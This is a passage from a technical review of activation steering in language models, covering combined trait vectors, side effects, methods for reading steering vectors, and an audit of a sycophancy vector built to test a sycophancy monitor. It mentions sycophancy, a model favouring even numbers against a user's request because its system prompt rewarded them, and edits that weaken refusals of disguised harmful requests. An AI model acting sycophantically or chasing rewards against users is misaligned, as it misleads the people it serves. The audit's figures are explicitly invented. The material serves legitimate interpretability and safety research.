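Developers may want a model that is both humorous and assertive, which means adding two vectors. Zeng and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general character traits, with both vectors at strength 2.5. They called a pair *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when applied alone. In a *dominant* pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a *destructive* pair, both fell by more than 20.

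| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 37% of the pairs worked as a developer would hope. Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that natural traits act as anchors. The model shows a natural trait without steering, so the trait can survive even if its vector stops working.

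The size of the combined edit may explain some of the failures. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, both at a strength of 2.5, move the activation as far as one of them would at about 3.5. If the resulting text is garbled, both traits will score badly even if they are compatible. Size can't easily explain why no pair that included a natural trait collapsed, unless natural traits have shorter vectors. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the damage comes from size alone, but the study didn't include this control.

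The vectors' lengths and angles also affect the result when two are added. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that lengths vary a lot between traits and layers, so the longer vector can dominate the sum. It also reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in one layer, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, their sum moves the activation by $1 + c$ along each of them. Adding "expert" would therefore cut the push along "concise" from 1 to 0.55, and adding "empathetic" would raise the push along "casual" from 1 to 1.46.

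### Perpendicular vectors still interact

One remedy is to make the trait vectors perpendicular, so that pushing along one doesn't move the activation along another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proposes a transformation that does this and concludes that developers can then steer traits independently. The proposal makes most sense for nearly parallel vectors, where pushing along one is almost the same as pushing along the other.

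The evidence from behaviour is less encouraging. In 2025, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* made trait vectors perpendicular by removing from each one whatever it shared with the others, but the models' behaviour hardly changed. This isn't very surprising for the Big Five personality traits and the Myers–Briggs types, whose vectors were nearly perpendicular already, scoring 97% to 99% on a measure that reaches 100% when there is no overlap. The third set, an informal collection of traits, is more informative because its vectors overlapped more, scoring 85%.

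*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) gives detailed results for Big Five vectors that did overlap considerably. The researchers interviewed steered models with a personality questionnaire and had a judge score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in scores between steering up and down in Llama-3-8B, first with the original vectors and then with exactly perpendicular ones.

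| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original | Largest other change, original | Change in that trait, perpendicular | Largest other change, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
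| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Removing all the overlap only reduced the average size of the largest side effect from 3.1 to 2.9. The steered answers were also less fluent than in the group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. The earlier paper had found that strictly perpendicular vectors steered much less effectively, and suggested that some traits share components that the model needs for coherent writing.

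Bhandari and colleagues interpret the side effects as movement along a broader social axis, on which a model becomes more open, agreeable, conscientious and outgoing, and less neurotic, at the same time. The judge may have exaggerated this by rating a pleasant interviewee favorably on every trait, as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example may have done when rating courtesy and honesty. Recording the steered model's behavior, as Sun and Zhang did with economic games, would help settle this.

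Steering along one trait's vector $v_i$ can change another behaviour $j$ even when $v_i$ is perpendicular to that behaviour's own trait vector $v_j$. As with inverted detectors, the effect depends on the behaviour's gradient $g_j$, not on $v_j$. For example, if $v_i = (1, 0)$, $v_j = (0, 1)$ and $g_j = (0.8, 0.6)$, each unit of steering along $v_i$ changes behaviour $j$ by 0.8, while each unit along $v_j$ changes it by only 0.6. To avoid the side effect, a developer would have to make $v_i$ perpendicular to $g_j$, but $g_j$ can differ from one prompt to the next.

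A low cosine between two traits' vectors is poor evidence that steering with one won't change the other trait. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that the cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction didn't usefully predict its effect on refusals. One of Goyal and Daumé's methods made the edit perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests, but safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points.

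Side effects also depend on which of two behaviours is steered, which cosine similarity can't capture because it is symmetric. When two behaviours affected each other significantly, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

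The cosine between two trait vectors can correctly show whether steering towards one trait will raise or lower the other, even when it gets the size of the change wrong. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between their vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering towards "nervous" made the model more careless, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* did better by estimating how the push changes as it travels through the model. It learned a linear map $W$ from the steered layer to a later one, using ordinary text, and trained a probe $r_j$ to detect each behaviour there. The forecast is

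$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j .$$

Forecasts of new vectors' side effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Among the largest forecasts, 68% to 78% had the right sign. The forecasts are accurate enough to suggest which side effects to test for, but not to replace the tests.

### When a side effect belongs to the trait

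A kindness vector that also makes a model warmer may be working as intended. Few people would call a completely cold reply kind, so some warmth is part of the concept, much as Schwartz's theory links caring with concern for equality. If the vector changes no related traits, it may have missed part of kindness.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points. This is hardly an error, because leaving out examples is one way to give a minimal answer. Steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, which is much harder to justify from the trait's description. Both are among the strongest side effects in the paper.

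Most side effects may come from something other than the behaviours' written descriptions. The similarity between the rubrics describing two behaviours had a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the side effects of steering. Shared wording is a crude guide to what one concept implies about another, but the correlation would probably be stronger if side effects mainly followed from the descriptions. About 64% of the variation in side effects came from a single pattern, in which the model wrote either fuller, more helpful answers or terser ones. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

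A developer can check whether warmth is an error by testing the steered model in situations where a response can be kind without being warm. A formal rejection letter, for instance, can be kind by explaining the decision and suggesting where else to apply. If the steered model adds only endearments, the vector has produced warmth instead of kindness. If it adds useful advice in a suitably formal tone, the warmth in its other responses is probably part of the trait.

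Comparing the steered model with one that has only been told to be kind can help identify the cause of the added warmth. If both models become warmer, the warmth in the vector probably came from its examples, and the developer can decide whether to balance it out. If only the steered model becomes warmer, the edit itself is the more likely cause, and a lower strength or a different layer may help.

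Other side effects are errors under almost any description of the intended trait, such as garbled sentences from an edit for kindness, or answers to disguised harmful requests from an edit meant to make the model answer harmless ones.

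## How can the contents of a direction be read?

Tests for side effects find only what a developer thinks to measure. Reading the vector could show the developer where to look, and could expose a confound before anyone steers with the vector. Researchers compare vectors with the model's vocabulary, decompose them with a sparse autoencoder, split them into components, train a model to describe them, or search for a text that affects the model in the same way. All of these methods can produce a readable answer that is wrong.

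### Comparing the vector with the vocabulary

A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with an output direction for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer, and a developer can apply it to a steering vector too:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(v)\,W_U .$$

Here Norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before its output, and the columns of $W_U$ are the output directions. The developer reads the direction by looking at the tokens with the highest scores in $z$. For a sycophancy vector, these might include "absolutely" and "brilliant". If they were line breaks and bullet points instead, the developer would suspect that the two sets of examples differed in format.

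This method needs no training and almost no computation. It is most reliable near the end of the network, where few layers remain between the vector and the output.

At earlier layers, the reading can be gibberish even when the vector steers well. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. The vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations could steer with over 90% accuracy, but their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens matched any correct answer, depending on the model. A *tuned lens*, which adds a small learned correction for each layer, raised the overall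 average from 1.8% to 2.3%.

Nadaf concludes that these vectors encode instructions rather than answers. The tasks almost guarantee part of that result, because the right answer depends on the word in the prompt, while the vector is the same for every prompt. A past-tense vector that pointed to "walked" and "sang" would also have to point to every other past tense. A trait vector, such as one for sycophancy, may be easier to read because sycophantic answers share some vocabulary. The reading would still miss sycophancy that shows in what the model agrees to rather than in the words it uses.

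A developer can also add the vector and apply the lens to later layers, after the model has processed it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the share of prompts with the right colour among the lens's top ten tokens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In a Llama model, adding the vector for capital cities produced up to 88% correct answers, but the lens detected the right city for at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer. Nadaf suggests that the vectors in Llama and Gemma redirect the computation without writing the answer in a form the lens can detect. Scoring may explain some of the gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the city appeared anywhere in five tokens, while the lens test counted only the city's first token in the next position. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, so a large gap there means that the model usually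 began its answer with a different token.

### Decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder

An SAE offers a richer set of units than the vocabulary, because many of its learned features correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why simply putting a steering vector through the SAE to see which features become active goes wrong. They use a corrigibility vector that they built for Gemma 2 2B from 340 contrasting pairs.

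An SAE computes the activity of feature $k$ roughly as

$$f_k(h) = \max(0,\; w_k^\top h + b_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the direction that detects the feature and $b_k$ is a learned constant, the bias. The SAE learned its biases from ordinary activations, which differ from steering vectors in two ways. They are much longer, and they contain default components that are present whatever the text. Subtracting one average from another cancels the default components, but the biases that were there to offset them remain.

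Suppose activations are all about −80 along some feature's direction, so the SAE has learned a bias of +80 and the feature is normally almost inactive. The average is −79 for sycophantic answers and −80 for candid ones, so the difference vector has a value of 1 along that direction. Given this vector, the SAE computes $1 + 80 = 81$, a strong activation for a feature that barely differs between the two sets. Making the vector ten times longer gives 90, so rescaling doesn't help.

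Mayne and colleagues demonstrated the problem by decomposing a vector of zeros, which contains nothing. The table lists every feature among the five most active for either vector.

| SAE feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.8 |

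A developer who interpreted the strongest features would mostly be describing the SAE's biases.

The other problem is that a steering vector has negative components, because some features are more common in the texts without the trait. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. An SAE sets negative values to zero, so these features disappear from the reading. A negative component can also make a different feature appear in the reading. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. A push of −1 along feature 14004 is therefore also a push of +0.82 along feature 3517, so feature 3517 appeared in the SAE's reading of the vector.

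Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the texts' activations instead of the vector, and subtracting afterwards:

$$c_k = \mathrm{mean}\, f_k(h^{+}) - \mathrm{mean}\, f_k(h^{-}).$$

The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and $c_k$ can be negative. In the example above, the feature's score falls from 81 to 1. However, each difference now contains the SAE's errors on two activations. Zhao and colleagues' denoising method compares features in much the same way.

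Even a correct decomposition of a direction into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can lack a feature for the intended concept. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) notes that some concepts don't appear as single features, and that niche ones may appear only in extremely large SAEs. If sycophancy is such a concept, the decomposition would show no "sycophancy" feature, even if the vector carried much of the trait.

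### A test on 950 concepts

If steering vectors encode the concepts they are named after, decomposing them into SAE features should recover the matching feature more often than chance. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a security benchmark, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about 4 in 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size, 20 features picked at random would include the match for about 1 concept in 950.

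The vectors could be at fault. Shukla found that vectors computed directly from activations seemed to align with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax, as one would expect if the two sets of examples differed in format. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the concepts' features. This fits the earlier evidence that optimised vectors can rely on shortcuts and that very different vectors can have similar effects.

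The SAE could also be the cause. If the vectors themselves went through the encoder, its biases could have filled the top 20 with mostly the same features every time, as in the zero-vector test. If a concept is split across many features, each of them may rank too low to be counted.

Matching labels is just as doubtful. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, and a match to a closely related feature counts as a miss. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept from features that produce it. Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output nearly tripled their steering scores on AxBench. A good steering vector might therefore align with a feature that produces the concept, while the benchmark's label belongs to one that only detects it.

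The concept's own example texts can help separate these explanations. If the labelled feature is no more active on them than on other texts, the problem is in the label or the SAE. If it is more active on them but missing from the decomposed vector, the problem is in the encoding. If the feature also ranks low when the subtraction is done feature by feature, the examples differ more in other respects than in the concept, and the vector is a poor match for its name. Without these checks, the 0.4% is only weak evidence that the vectors lack their concepts, though it is still a good reason not to name a vector after its top SAE features.

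Some researchers question whether learned features are the right units. The usual argument for SAEs is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, but in 2026 researchers disputed how common this is. If most neurons have one main function, a developer could compare each neuron's average activation on the two sets of examples, which would keep the negative differences.

### Splitting the vector into components

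In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a very small SAE on the differences that make up a single steering vector, a method they call *Steering Vector Dissection*. An SAE for general text, by contrast, has to cover everything a model might read.

In their main example, the positive texts were answers to medical research questions from the PubMedQA dataset, and the negative texts were answers to general instructions. For each token's activation in a medical answer, they found the most similar activation in a general answer and subtracted it. This should cancel much of what is specific to the token and leave the difference in context. They then trained an SAE with only 16 features on these differences, allowing about 4 to be active at a time. This avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found, because the SAE is applied to the same kind of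 vector it was trained on, and a consistent decrease can have its own feature.

To name each component, they steered the model with it and asked a language model how the answers had changed. Other language models then removed components that were irrelevant to the medical dataset, poorly described or redundant. Four remained in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20: terms from cell signalling and gene regulation, jargon about treatments and procedures, talk of research studies and findings, and clinical discussion of disease. One component in Llama-3.1-8B was frequent use of the word "patients", so part of a vector intended to capture medical knowledge was vocabulary.

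Hiramatsu and colleagues checked whether each component had a more consistent effect than the whole vector. They steered answers to 128 general instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and measured how similar the names were. Higher similarity means a more consistent effect.

| Model and layer | Mean difference | Components, average (number) | Least consistent component |
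|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.261 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.434 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.230 |

Every component was more consistent than the vector it came from. Some of this advantage comes from the filter, because randomly chosen individual differences also improved on the mean difference when filtered the same way. In most settings, though, the SAE gave more usable components, and they were more consistent.

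A simpler method, singular value decomposition, finds perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. On the medical data, it also found directions for cell signalling and disease, but at layer 15 of Llama it found others for climate change, neural networks and mental health. Real features need not be perpendicular, so requiring perpendicular directions may have produced mixtures of features.

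The filter is a weakness for someone checking a vector's fidelity, because it removes whatever is irrelevant to the positive dataset, and that could easily include a confound such as answer length. Only 2 to 4 of the 16 medical components passed the filter, so the developer should read the rejected ones too. The components also don't add up exactly to the usual vector. One general activation can be matched with several medical ones, so the average of the matched differences isn't the difference between the two overall averages.

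The method can also reveal components of a vector that oppose its label. In a second dataset, Hiramatsu and colleagues found that a vector labelled "unsafe" contained refusal components.

### Asking a trained model

The methods so far give a list of tokens, features or components, which someone still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. The *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at an early layer, rescaled to the same length:

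$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the system prompt behind a conversation. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it had to predict the words before or after the activations.

The oracle was not trained on difference vectors, but it could sometimes read them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's activations on the same harmless prompt. They gave the oracle these differences with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and used another model to predict from the reply what had changed. The predictions averaged 2 out of 5, which on their scale means identifying the subject of the advice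 but not that the advice was bad. A persona vector is also a difference, taken between average activations, so this is encouraging evidence, though a subject such as finance is probably easier to recognise than a manner such as flattery.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often gives wrong answers and wasn't trained to express doubt. Rescaling the vector corrects its length but doesn't restore the default components that subtraction removed.

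A direct question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a vector represents sycophancy may answer from general information about sycophancy rather than from the vector. Nadaf's work with small trained decoders shows how easily a decoder can score well without extracting information from its input. Decoders for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but decoders trained on scrambled colours did at least as well, because there are only a few common colours to guess.

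### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question altogether. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover the original:

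$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2 , \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so both models first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This first stage explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises that to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the two models don't seem to rely on a private code.

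The explanations contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. A persona vector is closer to a theme than to a detail, so explanations of it may be more reliable, but a single vector has no neighbouring tokens to check them against.

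A good reconstruction score also doesn't guarantee that the text mentions a trait. Suppose activations of length 1 have a variance of 0.4, and an NLA explains 75% of it. The average squared error is then 0.1. In *Gotta Catch them all*, activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine have a squared distance of only 0.02, so the NLA could leave out the persona entirely and hardly lower its score.

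An NLA can also work in reverse, from words to a vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. Because the edit contained the new word, it might have promoted "mouse" in general. A second experiment rules out this kind of direct promotion in another case. Opus had been giving even numbers, against the user's request, because its system prompt rewarded them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. A developer could use the same technique to check a persona vector, by editing an explanation to mention flattery, reconstructing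 it, and comparing the resulting direction with the one from contrasting examples.

### Can an explanation pick up a steered concept?

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs detect steering vectors. For each of 58 concepts, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of contrasting passages. They built the vectors at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, dropping "xylophones" because its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. They then added each vector while the model read 48 ordinary documents and had the NLA describe the resulting activations. A language model judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept.

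This design gives the NLA the vector added to a normal activation, rather than the vector alone. The combined input includes the activation's default components, which avoids the main difficulty with SAEs. However, the NLA's description also covers the document, so a developer needs its description of the same document without steering for comparison.

The NLA was trained on activations from layer 24, but its descriptions named the steered concept more reliably when it was given activations from layer 12 or 18. Giving it activations from many layers at once also made it more sensitive to steering. A short extra stage of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to steering. One likely reason is that the reward was based on comparing each claim with the document and its likely continuations, so the NLA may have learned to leave out concepts that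 came only from the steering vector.

This test is easier than reading an unknown persona vector. The standard push was strong, as long as a typical activation, and the judge was told which concept to look for. A description could also pass even if it mentioned several confounds alongside the concept. The test therefore measures whether the concept is detectable, but not whether the vector contains anything else.

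### Searching for a text with the same effect

Instead of describing the vector, a developer can search for a prompt that puts the model in the same state. Akar did this with a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. The search looks for a short string $s$ to put at the end of a prompt $x$. It compares activations at the fixed marker tokens between the prompt and the answer, at four layers:

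$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\, s) - t_{\ell,p}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $a_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\, s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and marker $p$ with the string in place, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the activation that steering produces without the string. The search starts from 20 meaningless tokens and runs for 250 rounds. In each round it tries small replacements and keeps the one that brings the activations closest to the target.

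In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the German vector at the marker tokens produced German answers to 90.0% of 30 questions. Text strings found separately for each question produced them for 86.7%, so text could reproduce almost all of the vector's effect.

However, most of the strings were unreadable. Akar then searched for a single string that would work on many questions. In some runs, another language model rewrote the string as fluent text halfway through the search.

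| Search on Gemma-2-2B | German answers to new questions | German answers when moved to Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 rewrites halfway | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B rewrites halfway | 83.3% | 100.0% |

(The 5.0% comes from the questions used in the search and the other figures from new ones, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.)

The readable strings worked better and transferred to a larger model, which suggests that they expressed the concept while the unreadable one relied on quirks of the small model. The search's score didn't distinguish the two kinds, because the final match with the target activations was about the same with or without rewriting. The reading also depends on which model rewrites the string. When the rewriting came only at the end, GPT-5.5's version produced German answers 70.0% of the time, while Llama's never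 did.

The output language is an easy case because "answer in German" both causes the behaviour and describes it. For a trait, text that causes the behaviour may not describe it. A search based on a sycophancy vector might find "please be gentle, the last review made me cry", which could make a model hold back criticism, but a reader would probably conclude that the vector stands for comfort. An exact match is also practically impossible because texts are discrete and activations are continuous. The search returns the nearest text it can find, even if no text is close.

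### The round-trip test

An NLA is trained to go from a vector to words and back to a vector. To measure how much of a trait description survives, a developer needs to go from words to a vector and back to words. In the *round-trip test*, the developer builds a vector from the description as usual, a reader who hasn't seen the description describes the vector, and someone compares the two texts. The reader can be a person or a model and can use any of the methods above, but must not see the trait's name, the example questions or the judge's rubric.

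The comparison should identify both the described behaviours missing from the reader's report and the reported behaviours missing from the description. Suppose the description covers agreeing with false claims, praising weak work, abandoning correct answers and avoiding criticism, and the reader reports agreement, praise and long answers. The report includes two of the four described behaviours and adds one that wasn't described. The developer now knows to check answer length and to test whether the steered model abandons correct answers.

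A vague reading such as "friendly and helpful" would fit many descriptions. In a stricter version of the test, a judge sees the reading alongside 20 trait descriptions, including close neighbours such as warmth and politeness, and picks the description that fits it best. A judge who guessed would be right 5% of the time. The stricter test is especially important for trained readers, because Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding true claims throughout training made explanations vaguer and more hedged.

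A failed round trip doesn't show whether the vector or the reader was at fault. Vectors with known contents, such as those Xenos and colleagues built with a planted topic, can help distinguish the two. A reader that misses a planted topic will probably miss a natural confound too. Random vectors are a useful control for false matches. An activation oracle will answer any question about them, and the answers show how often a meaningless vector seems to match a description.

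The test can catch a misreading that the usual judge shares, such as taking "honest" to mean "blunt". A reader who didn't know the intended trait could report "tactless criticism", which would reveal the mismatch. The test could still miss the error if the reader, like the generating model, tends to call blunt answers "honest". Asking the reader to describe behaviour without naming a trait or using a reader from a different company reduces that risk.

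## How would one audit a single trait from description to edit?

Suppose a company wants to test a monitor that flags sycophancy in a chat model's conversations. It needs a model that is sycophantic, and a developer plans to make one by steering, starting from the description "agrees with the user's stated view even when it is wrong". If the steering vector mostly makes replies warmer, the company will learn only whether its monitor can detect warmth.

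The developer, the model and all their results are invented. The published studies cited along the way are real.

### Write the predictions first

Before generating any examples, the developer writes down what the edit should change, what it should leave alone and which results would count as failure. Otherwise, a developer who sees warmer replies could easily decide that warmth was part of sycophancy all along.

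| Prediction (invented) | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The model agrees more often with false views that the user states | up by at least 25 percentage points |
| It doesn't endorse the same false claims when the user rejects them | up by at most 5 points |
| Replies become only a little warmer | up by at most 15 points out of 100 |
| Arithmetic stays accurate | down by at most 3 points |
| The added agreement doesn't come mainly from warmth | warmth accounts for at most half |

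The limit on warmth leaves some room because a reply that agrees with someone usually sounds friendlier.

The developer also decides in advance how to read the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares three source texts (the prompt, the answer, or both) and two readings (the last token or an average over tokens). Trying all six combinations and reporting only the best would inflate the result, so the developer chooses the average over the answer's tokens.

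A pass mark set in advance can stop a project early. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations, they found one with an AUROC of 0.81, but they had measured it on the same conversations they used to build it. When they held out whole questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With more data, the best held-out results were 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. Both were below their pass mark of 0.70, so they didn't test an intervention. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.00 when detecting whether the user had objected. This *positive control* shows that the procedure could find a strong direction when one existed.

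### Build the examples and compare the vectors

The developer builds two sets of examples. The *prompted set* comes from the usual persona-vector procedure. For the *dialogue set*, six people who haven't seen the prompted set write 200 pairs of short dialogues on other topics. In each pair, the assistant accepts a user's false claim in one version and corrects it in the other. Someone else writes the test questions.

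Warmth is the suspected confound, so the same six people also write 200 pairs for a warmth vector. The assistant corrects the user in both versions of each pair, once warmly and once coolly, so warmth changes while agreement stays the same.

The developer extracts all the vectors at the same layer and compares their directions.

| Vectors compared (invented) | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Prompted vector, from two halves of its examples | 0.96 |
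| Prompted vector and dialogue vector | 0.48 |
| Prompted vector and warmth vector | 0.62 |
| Dialogue vector and warmth vector | 0.21 |

The prompted vector is reliable, but it resembles the warmth vector more than it resembles the other sycophancy vector. A shared format can't explain this, because the warmth examples have the same format and writers as the dialogue set. A round-trip test also suggests an overlap with warmth, because the reader's output for the prompted vector is "reassurance, compliments and agreement".

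These results justify suspicion but not rejection. The developer still has to find out whether the warmth in the vector causes the agreement.

### Comparison vectors

Adding a *random vector* of equal length shows what any edit of that size would do. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the effect of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they matched the directions by KL divergence on neutral text instead of by length. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several vectors chosen to improve pneumonia detection weren't clearly better than 20 random ones.

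The number of random vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. If $k$ of $B$ random vectors do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 10 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 0.09. The developer uses 99, which lowers it to 0.01. It also helps to include edits that should do nothing, such as adding zero or replacing an activation with itself. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ran four of these alongside every 32 random interventions to check that the editing software itself wasn't changing the output.

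A *shuffled vector* tests whether the labels matter. The developer flips a coin for each pair, swaps the sycophantic and candid labels if it lands heads, and averages as before. If shuffled vectors generally steer as well as the real one, the effect comes from the texts or the procedure rather than the labelled difference.

However, rescaling a shuffled vector can restore much of the original direction, and this may have happened in Yuan and Vlachos's control. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, with cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93.

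Luo and colleagues show that the spread of these cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert},$$

where $d_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The formula gave 0.61 for their data, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out, so adding more pairs wouldn't solve the problem. A developer should report each shuffled vector's cosine with the real one next to its effect.

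A *confound-only vector* shows whether the suspected confound could produce the effect. Published results are mixed. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had built without any sycophancy data. On average, these role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built to target sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, although their cosine similarities with that vector were below 0.17. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the reduction from both the role vectors and the targeted vector may not depend on direction. By contrast, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that a praise vector had no measurable effect on agreement with users' claims.

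The last comparison uses the *description as a prompt*, without a vector, to show how the model behaves when given only the description.

### Choose questions that can expose a mistake

An edit against sycophancy can look successful because it makes the model disagree with users whether they are right or wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, with the user wrong in one version of each question and right in the other. They scored two models in two ways. All four results improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right.

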